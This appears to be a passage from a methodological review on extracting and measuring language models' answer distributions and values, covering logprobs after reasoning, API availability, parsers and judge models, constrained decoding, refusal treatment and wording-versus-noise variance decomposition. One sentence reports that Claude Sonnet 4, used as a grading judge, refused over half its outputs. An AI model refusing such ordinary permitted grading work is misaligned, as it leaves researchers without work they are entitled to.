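### Label probabilities after reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes a chain of intermediate text, called a *trace*, before its answer. If $z$ is a trace, the probability of answer $a$ is

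$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

The formula averages the answer's probability over reasoning traces, weighting each trace by how likely it is. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) both distinguish this average from the probability the same model gives the answer without a trace. Forcing a label at the start of the reply measures the probability without a trace.

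Reading the label after the model has finished reasoning brings back sampling noise, because the researcher sees $P(a \mid x, z)$ for only one randomly drawn trace. Write $p_z$ for this probability and $p$ for its average over all traces. The variance of a single sampled answer, coded 1 for $a$ and 0 for anything else, splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[p_z(1-p_z)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_z(p_z)$$

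The first term on the right comes from randomness in sampling the answer once the trace is complete. Reading the answer's probability instead of sampling an answer removes this term, but not the second, which comes from randomness in sampling the trace.

In the earlier example, a model agrees in the 40% of replies where it considers tradition and disagrees in the rest. Suppose that "agree" has a probability of 99% after a trace about tradition and 1% after any other. The overall probability of "agree" is then 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 40.2%, but a researcher who measures it after a single trace would get either 99% or 1% and could easily mistake that for a firm conviction.

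The total variance in this example is 0.240, of which 0.230 comes from the trace. Averaging the label probability over 100 traces gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, while counting 100 written answers gives 4.9. Token probabilities therefore barely reduce the error when the trace determines the answer, but they help much more when the trace leaves it open. If "agree" had a probability of 40% after every trace, one trace would be enough to measure that probability.

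Label probabilities have to be averaged across traces before they are rescaled. Suppose that A and B have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 after one trace, and 0.002 and 0.018 after another, where the model would probably continue with a sentence. Rescaling each trace first and then averaging gives 50% for A. Averaging first, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does with its independently sampled traces, gives 88%. The results differ because the labels have only 2% of the probability after the second trace, and neither figure is reliable unless we know what the model would have written after that trace.

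*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the answer probabilities as a sequence that changes as the model writes its reasoning trace. At each step, the distribution averages over every way the reasoning could continue. It equals $P(a \mid x)$ before the first step, and at the end it depends entirely on the trace the model happened to write. A researcher who wants the model's overall tendency needs the distribution at the start, and can estimate it only by sampling many complete traces.

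Reasoning before answering reduces one of the earlier problems, sensitivity to spacing in the answer label. In *Mind the Gap*, the choice between "A" with and without a space changed the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.5 points when it answered directly and by 0.5 points when it reasoned first. The label is easier to extract after written reasoning, but the reasoning varies from run to run.

### Which commercial models return token probabilities

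Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can read the probability of every token. As of December 2026, access to these probabilities is much more limited for commercial models, and most limited for the most capable ones.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to request token probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, so token probabilities are unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow it, but their token probabilities describe answers given without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so its label probabilities may not match the answers that most developers receive.

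Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced in July 2025 that token probabilities were available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that these two models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models but did not cover Gemini 4.

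It is less clear whether all of xAI's Grok models return token probabilities. Pydantic, which publishes a software library for working with many companies' models, documents a setting that requests these probabilities from xAI, but this doesn't prove that every Grok model returns them.

Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns an empty field. The request produces no error, so researchers who reuse code written for another company's model have to check that they received the probabilities.

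Prefilling is no longer an alternative on Anthropic's newest models either. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for skipping introductory remarks and enforcing a format. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models return an error when a reply is prefilled, as Claude Fable 5 already did, and that developers can't switch off the models' reasoning. Researchers measuring these models' values therefore have to sample complete replies and extract the answers from the text.

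## Parsed text, restricted output and stated probabilities

A person can usually tell which option a written reply chooses, but a study with thousands of replies needs a rule or a second model to do this. Researchers can avoid free text by restricting what the model may write, scoring the full text of each option, or asking the model to state a probability for each one.

### Matching patterns in the text

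The simplest rule searches the reply for fixed patterns. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on questions with correct answers, looks for phrases such as "The answer is (A)". If it finds none, it takes the first letter from A to D that stands alone in the last sentence. The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found that the rule read 98.5% of them correctly. The rule scores replies it can't match as incorrect. That makes sense for a test but not for a value item, which has no incorrect answer.

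Pattern matching relies on a phrase meaning the same thing wherever it appears. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in written replies, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it has fewer than 50 characters. An earlier version of the pattern missed several refusals because the models had used a curly apostrophe and the pattern had a straight one. The pattern can also match replies that are not refusals, such as "I cannot overstate how much family matters", which answers the question firmly. The length rule suits studies with long replies, but on a questionnaire it would discard "Strongly agree".

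*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice website, to 72 models and searched their answers for keywords. It coded ambiguous or multi-paragraph answers as refusals, so its refusal rate partly measures answer length. A model that wrote three paragraphs in favour of a policy would count as refusing.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) uses a looser rule. It scores each option by how closely any stretch of the reply resembles it and by whether the surrounding words are positive or negative. This rule can handle a reply that mentions several options, but it treats nearby praise as support. If a model praises an option before rejecting it, the rule could record that option as the model's choice.

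### A second model as the reader

A second language model can classify or score replies that fit no set pattern. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in Sweden's 2026 election, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each text into one of five stances or a refusal category. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used the median score from three judge models, with the name of the model that wrote each reply hidden from them.

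This approach assumes that the judge reads replies as people would. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) checked this for GPT-4.1 in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* GPT-4.1 rated paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejects a limit on rights) to 5 (strongly endorses it), and two people rated 100 of the same paragraphs. The two people gave identical ratings 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The judge was two or more points away from either person on only four paragraphs. Its ratings were about as good as a person's, but a difference of one point on a single reply means little. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but over half of its outputs were refusals.

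Errors that lean one way do more damage than errors that cancel out. Suppose that a judge reads 10% of disagreements as agreement and never makes the opposite mistake. If a model really agrees in a share $p$ of its replies, the judge reports

$$q = p + 0.1\,(1-p)$$

A model that agrees half the time scores 55%, and one that agrees 10% of the time scores 19%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. A researcher who knows the error rate from a hand-labelled sample can correct the scores by solving the equation for $p$, provided that the judge errs at the same rate on every model's replies.

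A judge may also answer the question instead of grading the reply. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that quoted a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was an answer letter, so the model was about to answer the quoted item. The scoring program still produced a forecast by rescaling the tiny probabilities of the permitted numbers. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance.

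When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, the answer letters disappeared from first place on all three models. The risk extends to grading. In OpenCompass, a software package for evaluating models, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a lettered item and then read the judge's first A or B. Researchers who use a judge this way should remove the item's answer instruction from the judge's prompt.

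### Restricting the output

Software can restrict a model's output to the valid options. At each step, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If every answer is one token long, this only rescales the label probabilities. With longer options, the result can be very different from rescaling the probabilities of whole options, because the software checks only whether the text so far could still become a valid answer.

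Suppose the options are "Very important" and "Not important". Without restrictions, a model would write "Not sure" in 60% of replies, "Very important" in 39% and "Not important" in 1%. The software allows "Not" as the first word, with its full probability of 61%, because a valid option begins with it. The software then forbids "sure", so the model has to write "important". This raises "Not important" from 1% to 61%, whereas discarding the invalid replies would have raised it to 2.5%.

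In general, the probability of an answer $s$ under restriction is

$$P_{\text{con}}(s) = \prod_i \frac{P(s_i \mid s_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in C(s_{<i})} P(t \mid s_{<i})}$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$th token, $s_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $C(s_{<i})$ is the set of permitted tokens at that point. The denominators can differ from one option to another, so the restriction can change the ratio between two options' probabilities.

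In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025), a model completing a line of code gave an unsuitable function name a probability of 0.20%. Restricting the output raised this to 57.70%, because the name began the same way as one that the software had forbidden. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds that the distortion can build up when a format repeatedly forces tokens that the model would rarely have written, such as quotation marks and field names. Option labels that start with different tokens avoid the problem in the programming example.

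*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that restricting the final answer generally improved performance when the prompt, format and reasoning stayed the same. The findings are compatible because an invalid answer on a test is always wrong, so moving its probability to the valid options can't make the correct one less likely. But on a value item, the invalid answer may be a refusal, so restriction, like prefilling, assumes that the model has a choice to report.

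### Scoring whole answers

Sequence scoring is the perplexity method, which rates the full text of each option. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) calls a version of it the older method and uses it for models that have had no training in following instructions. If option $a$ consists of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, its score is

$$\hat{p}(a) \propto \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{L} P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

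Without the exponent $1/L$, long options would usually lose because they contain more tokens. The method still assumes that a likely string is a preferred answer. Guo and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Holtzman and others, note that generic phrases can gain probability for reasons unrelated to the question.

The length correction can also flatten the distribution. Suppose each option of the invented item has four tokens, a label followed by text that the model copies from the prompt with near certainty. The score is then the label's probability raised to the power 1/4, which is the same as sampling the label at temperature 4. The distribution changes from 5%, 15%, 45% and 35% to 18%, 23%, 31% and 29%, and the mean falls from 3.10 to 2.70. The correction flattens options of different lengths by different amounts, which can change their ranking.

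### Asking the model for a distribution

A researcher can also ask the model to write down a probability for each option, which gives a whole distribution in one reply without access to token probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted this method because Meister and colleagues had already found it better than using token probabilities or asking for a string of sample answers in one reply.

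*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models specialised in human behaviour tended to come closer when their answers were sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

Those comparisons measure a model's knowledge of people. Asking a model how likely *it* is to agree instead assumes that it can predict its own replies. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show how far a model's statements and samples can diverge. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to draw an outcome for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five common families of distribution, it could correctly state the type and parameters in at least 90% of cases. Without special training,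 larger models were no better at sampling.

The prompt supplied the distribution in that experiment, so the result doesn't directly test what models report about their own tendencies. It does show that a researcher can't take a stated 70% as evidence that the model would agree in 70% of its replies. The stated probability is also generated text, so it can change between runs and needs repeated sampling like any other answer.

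### Three methods on the same value questions

Shen and colleagues compared first-token, sequence and text scoring on 206 World Values Survey items, using models from five families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For text scoring, they sampled ten replies per prompt at temperature 1. They asked each question in three ways: with a plain instruction, with the reply prefilled with "Certainly! I would select option", and with a solved example about which animal lives in water. In separate tests, they reversed the option labels or replaced the letters with numbers.

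A stable method should give the same answer each time. The researchers recorded how often the top answer changed, which they call the *mismatch rate*. They also measured how much the whole distribution changed, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

Sequence scoring was the most stable method overall. Its distributions moved least on every model when the prompt style changed, but its top answer was clearly steadier than those of other methods only on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Flattening could help explain this pattern. With four-token options, a fall in a label's probability from 90% to 60% lowers the sequence score only from 63% to 53%. But if all the options are the same length, flattening doesn't affect how often the top answer changes.

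Neither text nor first-token scoring was consistently more stable, although text was more stable under label changes in the Llama and Qwen families. In contrast, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that written answers are more robust on knowledge questions. The small samples may explain part of the difference. If a model agrees with a two-option item in 60% of its replies, two batches of ten replies will have different majority answers 39% of the time, even with identical prompts and ties broken at random. The text mismatch rates include this sampling noise, which the other two methods don't have. A fairer comparison would also measure the mismatch between batches from the same prompt.

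First-token scoring also depended on whether the label was scored with or without a space in front of it. On some models, such as Bloomz, choosing the wrong version could change over half of the top answers. Shen and colleagues counted both versions in their main experiments. They also tried to correct for each model's preference for particular labels, which cut the first-token mismatch rate between prompt styles from 59.9% to 27.0% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But ten of the 13 models they tested with this correction still had rates above 20%.

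### Stability and information

A method can be stable because its results don't depend on the question. Shen and colleagues give the example of a method that assigns equal probability to every option, whatever the item or wording. It would pass every robustness test but provide no information about the model.

Their results for Falcon 7B look like a mild case of this. The label correction cut the average Jensen–Shannon distance between prompt styles from 0.310 to 0.037, so the distributions barely differed between styles, but the top answer still changed 40.3% of the time. Nearly equal probabilities would explain both results, because a tiny shift could then change the top answer.

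The researchers therefore tested whether the scores also respond to relevant information. They told each model to answer as someone from one of six countries, and measured how much closer the answers moved to that country's survey results. First-token scores improved the most for most models. Written answers changed less for several, including Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers conclude that text fails to capture a change in the underlying probabilities. For a study of what users read, though, the smaller change may be the correct result, because the score should barely move if naming a country barely changes the replies.

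In another test, the models rated actions in everyday situations, such as taking in elderly in-laws or looking for a nearby care home. A model that rates family as very important should favour taking them in. Shen and colleagues reported that most correlations between value scores and action ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 in their preprint and 0.2 to 0.4 in the published version.

A correlation of 0.4 means that value scores account for only 16% of the variance in the ratings. Correcting for label preferences raised the first-token correlation for Qwen 2.5 72B from 0.35 to 0.40, so those preferences explain only a little of why the correlation is weak. The action ratings are also answers to questions, so a higher correlation would still not show that value scores predict behaviour.

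### Eight methods for predicting people

*Survey Response Generation*, the largest comparison of extraction methods, tested them against real people's answers. Ahnert and colleagues used ten open-weight models (counting two Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning) to produce 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a survey respondent and told the model to predict that person's answer as a political scientist would. Three of the four surveys asked about votes in American or German elections, and the fourth asked Americans about social and cultural change.

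The table compares each method with plain first-token scoring, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are better. "Stability" is agreement between answers when the options changed order or gained letter labels.

| Method | Match to individuals | Stability | Match to subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, vocabulary restricted to options | 0.75 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
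| Restricted choice | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Written reasoning, then restricted choice | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Stated distribution | 1.44 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| Free text, then classification | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Free text, then stated distribution | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

All the differences are statistically significant except −0.03, 0.42 and 0.01. Restricted choice did well on individuals and used little computation, while stated distributions matched subgroups best. In the two free-text methods, the same model wrote the reply and then classified it.

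Results differed widely between surveys, which the averages do not show. The researchers also measured individual accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Restricted choice raised this score by 0.242 on the 2017 German vote. On the American survey about social change, which is the most like a value questionnaire of the four, the gain was 0.015 and not statistically significant. On the 2016 American vote, no method matched subgroups significantly better than plain first-token scoring.

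The comparison also penalises first-token scoring for producing more invalid answers, which count as wrong in the F1 scores. The figures in the table leave out any set-up with more than 10% invalid answers.

This ranking may not hold for a model's own values. Ahnert and colleagues could check each prediction against a person's real answer, but no such answer exists for the model itself. Preventing refusals helps with prediction because every respondent in the data gave an answer, but it could hide how the model usually responds to a value question. The researchers say their findings have yet to be tested in studies of models' own alignment.

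### What to do with refusals

Suppose that a model answers an item 100 times, with 40 replies that agree, 10 that disagree and 50 that refuse. Its rate of agreement depends on how the researcher treats the refusals:

| Treatment | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Split them evenly between the two options | (40 + 25) / 100 | 65% |
| Count them as a separate category | 40 / 100 | 40% |

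If $v$ is the share of valid replies, $a$ is the rate of agreement among them and $K$ is the number of options, the three results are $a$, $va + (1-v)/K$ and $va$.

The choice of treatment can reverse a comparison between models. A second model that never refuses and agrees 70% of the time looks less favourable than the first if the researcher drops refusals, but more favourable under the other two treatments. The choice matters much less when refusals are rare. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. At 2.9%, a model with 80% agreement among its valid replies would score 80%, 79% or 78%, depending on the treatment.

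Dropping refusals assumes that they would have divided in the same proportions as the valid answers. If the refusals could have gone either way, a forced choice could give anywhere from 40% to 90% agreement. Splitting refusals between the options treats each one as indifference. Shen and colleagues justify this by arguing that an invalid reply carries no information about the options, and note that it leaves the majority answer unchanged. Splitting also makes a model that always refuses look perfectly balanced and stable. Counting refusals separately gives the share of replies in which a user would see the model agree.

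*Framing the Narrative* instead resubmits a failed prompt up to five times and excludes it only if all six attempts fail. With a 50% refusal rate, fewer than 2% of prompts would remain unanswered. The retries also give more weight to topics that the model usually avoids. Suppose a model never refuses on one topic and agrees 20% of the time, but on another it refuses 80% of the time and agrees in 90% of its valid replies. With equal numbers of prompts on both topics, pooling the valid first attempts gives 32% agreement, and pooling after retries gives 50%. Averaging within each topic first, then across the two, gives 55% with or without retries.

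No single treatment suits every claim, so a study should publish the counts of agreement, disagreement and refusal for each item. Readers can then calculate all three figures.

### A new reading or a new task

Two extraction methods can disagree because one parses the model's output incorrectly or because they give the model different tasks. Better parsing can fix only the first problem. If a pattern rule and a judge score the same replies differently, the disagreement comes only from how they interpret the replies. Asking for a paragraph instead of a number changes the prompt, so the model may respond differently.

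Samway and colleagues used the same scenarios in both formats. For ratings from 1 to 5, they used the probabilities of the five digits. For written answers, they sampled five paragraphs at temperature 0.6 and had the judge rate them. The two formats gave very different score distributions for Llama 3.3 70B and similar ones for Qwen 2.5 72B. On 20 scenarios that four people also rated, no model differed significantly from the people in the numerical format, but nine of eleven did in the written one. With so few scenarios and people, this is only weak evidence that the models' numerical ratings matched the people's. The temperature and scoring method changed along with the task, so the results can't show which of the three caused the gap between formats.

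A questionnaire and free-text responses to situations can give almost unrelated rankings of the same model's values. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites a result from STONIC, the value-profiling protocol, in which the two rankings had a median correlation of only 0.04. Some of that gap may come from extraction, since STONIC's scoring pipelines also disagreed about identical text. But *GYROval* also reports a spot check for another benchmark, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced and took neither side. A forced choice between the same two options would have recorded a preference each time.

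Even the number of questions in a prompt can change a model's answers. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer 16 survey questions as thousands of different respondents. When it answered all 16 in one reply, its answers were about 8% closer to the human distributions than when it answered each question separately. The single reply also took less than half the computing time, so a researcher could easily adopt it to save money without realising that it changes the measurement.

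A researcher can separate the two causes by asking for a written answer that ends with a number, then having a judge rate the text with the number removed. If the judge's ratings match the model's numbers, any remaining gap between these answers and number-only answers comes from asking the model to write, not from how the researcher read the reply.

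## Telling run-to-run noise from the effect of prompt wording

When a model answers two wordings of an item differently, the cause may be the wording or chance variation between runs. Researchers can't tell which if they ask each wording only once.

Suppose a researcher puts many two-option items to two models, with two wordings per item and one answer per wording, and both models answer the two wordings differently on half of the items. One model might be choosing at random every time, while the other never varies between runs but reverses its answer on half of the items when the wording changes, and the data would look the same. Repeating each prompt once would distinguish the two models, because the random one would repeat its answer only half of the time.

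### How much of the spread comes from wording

At temperature 1 the invented item has a run variance of 0.69. Suppose that its mean also depends on the wording, and that the means for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the wording variance is 0.04. The score on run $r$ of wording $w$ is then

$$Y_{wr} = \mu + \phi_w + \varepsilon_{wr}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all wordings, $\phi_w$ is the shift that a wording causes, and $\varepsilon_{wr}$ is the noise in a single run. If the researcher averages $n$ runs for each wording, the noise in that average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ (the squared standard error from before). The shifts and the noise are independent, so their variances add:

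$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_w) = \sigma_\phi^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

| Runs per wording | Wording variance | Remaining run variance | Expected variance between averages | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.690 | 0.730 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.138 | 0.178 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 85% |

With one run per wording, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.85. A researcher could easily conclude that the model is very sensitive to wording, when the true standard deviation between wordings is 0.2. Adding more wordings doesn't help, because a thousand wordings with one run each would give a very precise estimate of the total variance (0.73), which includes run-to-run noise, instead of the variance between wordings (0.04).

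Greedy decoding removes most of the run-to-run noise, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording. When the answer is a single token, a rewording that lowers the model's probability of agreeing from 51% to 49% completely reverses the recorded answer, from agree to disagree.

### Subtracting the noise

With at least two runs per wording, the researcher can estimate the noise and remove it. Let $S_b^2$ be the sample variance of the wording averages and $s_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same wording, averaged over the wordings. The estimate of the wording variance is

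$$\hat\sigma_\phi^2 = S_b^2 - \frac{s_w^2}{n}$$

If 20 runs per wording give $S_b^2 = 0.0745$ and $s_w^2 = 0.69$, the estimated variance due to wording is 0.0745 − 0.69/20 = 0.04. The formula still works if run variance differs between wordings, because it uses the average run variance.

The subtraction is correct on average but can be far off in a single study. With six wordings, 20 runs each and roughly normal scores, the estimate has a typical error of 0.047, which is larger than the wording variance. About a fifth of such studies would get a negative estimate. Increasing to 100 runs per wording reduces the typical error only to 0.030, because most of the remaining error comes from using just six wordings. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, likewise warns that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate.

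Averaging the estimates over many items helps, provided that the same wordings don't shift all the items together. The average should include the negative estimates. If wording had no effect on any item, about 58% of the estimates in the six-wording design would be negative, and replacing them with zero would raise the average from 0 to 0.008.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how robust models are to changes in the prompt, extends the same decomposition to items, wordings and runs. But its main analysis uses only two components, so the paper treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound on the variance that the prompt changes alone cause.

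### A version for answers without a scale

For options that have no order, Scherrer and colleagues developed a version that uses probabilities and entropy instead of means and variances. Their *action likelihood* is the probability that a reply to one wording expresses a preference for a given action. The *marginal action likelihood* averages this over the wordings:

$$\bar{p}(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(a \mid z)$$

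Here $p(a \mid z)$ is the likelihood of action $a$ under wording $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that wording. Scherrer and colleagues gave their six wordings equal weight. They note that the analyst has to choose the weights, because nobody has a good model of how users phrase such questions, and that a different choice can change the result.

With $Z$ equally weighted wordings, the entropy of the marginal distribution splits into two parts:

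$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer when the wording is unknown. The first sum is the average uncertainty within a wording. The second is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the wordings. To see why the identity holds, write each KL term as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar{p}) = -H(p_z) - \sum_a p_z(a)\log \bar{p}(a)$$

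Averaging over wordings replaces $p_z(a)$ with $\bar{p}(a)$ in the last sum, so that sum becomes $H(\bar{p})$. The rest of the expression cancels the average entropy within wordings.

Take an item with two options and two wordings. In one case the wording largely decides the answer, and in the other it has no influence:

| | Agreement, wording 1 | Agreement, wording 2 | Total entropy | Average within wordings | Divergence between wordings |
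|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording matters | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Only chance matters | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

Each model agrees in half of its replies, but the model in the top row is fairly decided under each prompt, in a direction that depends on the prompt. The marginal distribution alone would make both models look completely undecided. The top-row model's overall 50% also depends on how much weight each wording gets. If three quarters of users chose wording 1, the figure would be 70%.

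Decomposing the variance instead of the entropy leads to the same conclusion but gives different numbers. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the total variance is 0.25 in both rows. In the top row, 0.09 of that is within wordings and 0.16 is between them. Wording therefore accounts for 64% of the variance but 53% of the entropy, so a share of variance from one study isn't comparable with a share of entropy from another.

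### What the method showed in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues applied it to 28 models and 1,367 moral scenarios. Of the scenarios, 687 were clear-cut, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. They counted a model as certain if its average entropy within a wording was below 0.7 bits, which is roughly an 80/20 split. They counted it as consistent if the divergence between the six wordings was below 0.4 bits.

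Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear-cut scenarios, but six small ones had unusually high total entropy. Decomposing the entropy revealed two different reasons. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were fairly certain under any one wording but chose different actions under different wordings. Some of these reversals depended on the order of the options, and others on the question template. The smallest Flan-T5 model and two small BLOOMZ models were consistent across wordings but uncertain under each one. Better prompts might have helped the OpenAI models, but there is little reason to think they would have helped the other three.

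Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences, with splits of about 80/20 on average. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences partly explained this, but didn't test it.

The scoring can blur the decomposition because the researchers set a model's likelihood to 50% under any wording where it never gave a valid answer to the scenario. Suppose a model always picks the same action under five wordings and always refuses under the sixth. It has never chosen the other action, yet it scores 0.17 bits of uncertainty within wordings and 0.25 bits of divergence between them. Counting refusal as a separate answer would correctly put all of the variation between wordings, since the model responds the same way every time within each one.

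These results describe models from 2023. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, some lightly edited, to 22 mostly newer models, using the same six wordings and running each ten times. In the typical scenario, 19 of the 22 models favoured the action that followed the moral rule. Newer releases from most providers were more decisive than older ones.

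The paper's main measure is the marginal action likelihood, and how large a wording effect it can hide depends on its value. A marginal likelihood of 5% has a total entropy of 0.29 bits, so neither noise nor wording can contribute much variation. One near 50% could come from either row of the table above.

### Noise that looks like inconsistency

Entropy estimated from a few answers is too low on average, and from a single answer it is always zero. With one run per wording, the estimated uncertainty within each wording is therefore zero, and the entropy method counts all the variation as an effect of wording.

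More runs make this error smaller but don't remove it. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the simple estimate is too low on average and derives the approximate size of the error. With $K$ options and $N$ answers it is

$$-\frac{K-1}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

where one nat is 1.44 bits. Suppose that wording has no effect on a two-option item, and that a researcher collects five answers for each of six wordings. The average entropy within wordings is too low by 1/10 = 0.100 nats. The total entropy uses all 30 answers, so it is too low by only 1/60 = 0.017 nats. The divergence is the total minus the average within wordings, so it comes out too high by

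$$0.100 - 0.017 = 0.083 \text{ nats} = 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Noise alone thus makes the wordings look inconsistent. The divergence equals the mutual information between wording and answer, the amount that knowing the wording tells someone about the answer. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, proves the general formula. For $Z$ wordings, $K$ options and $N$ answers in total, the bias is approximately

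$$\frac{(Z-1)(K-1)}{2N}$$

in nats. The approximation is rough for such small samples. With six wordings and five answers each, the exact bias is about 0.14 bits if the true split is 50/50, about 0.09 bits if it is 95/5, and zero if the model always gives the same answer. Uncertain models therefore look more sensitive to wording than decided ones, even when neither is sensitive at all.

Scherrer and colleagues used this design for the clear-cut scenarios. The bias in the divergence is well below their threshold of 0.4 bits, so it wouldn't make a typical model look inconsistent. The Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ models scored as consistent even though the bias made them look less consistent, which strengthens that finding. The "certain" label is less reliable, because five answers per wording understate the uncertainty within a wording by about 0.14 bits. The ambiguous scenarios had ten answers per wording,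 which reduces the bias in the divergence to about 0.06 bits, so the two sets of consistency scores aren't quite comparable.

The bias can be corrected by subtracting its expected value, which Bâ shows doesn't make the estimate any noisier in large samples. This correction works badly when there are too few answers for the number of options. On a ten-point item with six wordings and five runs each, it would subtract 1.08 bits, which is too much to trust. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the same correction to measurements inside neural networks. Where the data were too sparse, the corrected values fell as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

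A researcher can also estimate the noise from the data by repeatedly shuffling an item's answers among its wordings and recalculating the divergence after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any connection between wording and answer, so the average result is the divergence that noise alone would produce.

### A study with 100 runs per prompt

The fullest application of the variance method comes from creative writing. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model, for 12,000 replies. They counted the ideas in each reply, and an automated scorer rated the ideas' originality from 1 to 5.

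The paper divides the variance into four components. The *interaction* is the part that arises because a prompt helps some models more than others. The paper doesn't state the interaction's share of the variance in the number of ideas, so the table gives the remainder.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
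| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Someone who tested one model with one run per prompt would see only the spread from the last three rows. Noise would account for about 18% of that spread for originality, which is tolerable, but 69% for the number of ideas, which would make the study nearly useless for that score. With 100 runs per prompt, noise falls to about 2% of the spread even for the number of ideas.

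The 36.4% of the variance attributed to prompts doesn't estimate the effect of wording. Five of the ten prompts changed the task, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet or by asking it to avoid generic ideas. Four others made smaller changes, such as a rephrasing, a different order or typing errors, and their originality scores were similar to the basic prompt's. Most of the prompt variance must therefore come from instructions that changed the meaning. Creative tasks also leave far more room for variation than a four-option item does.

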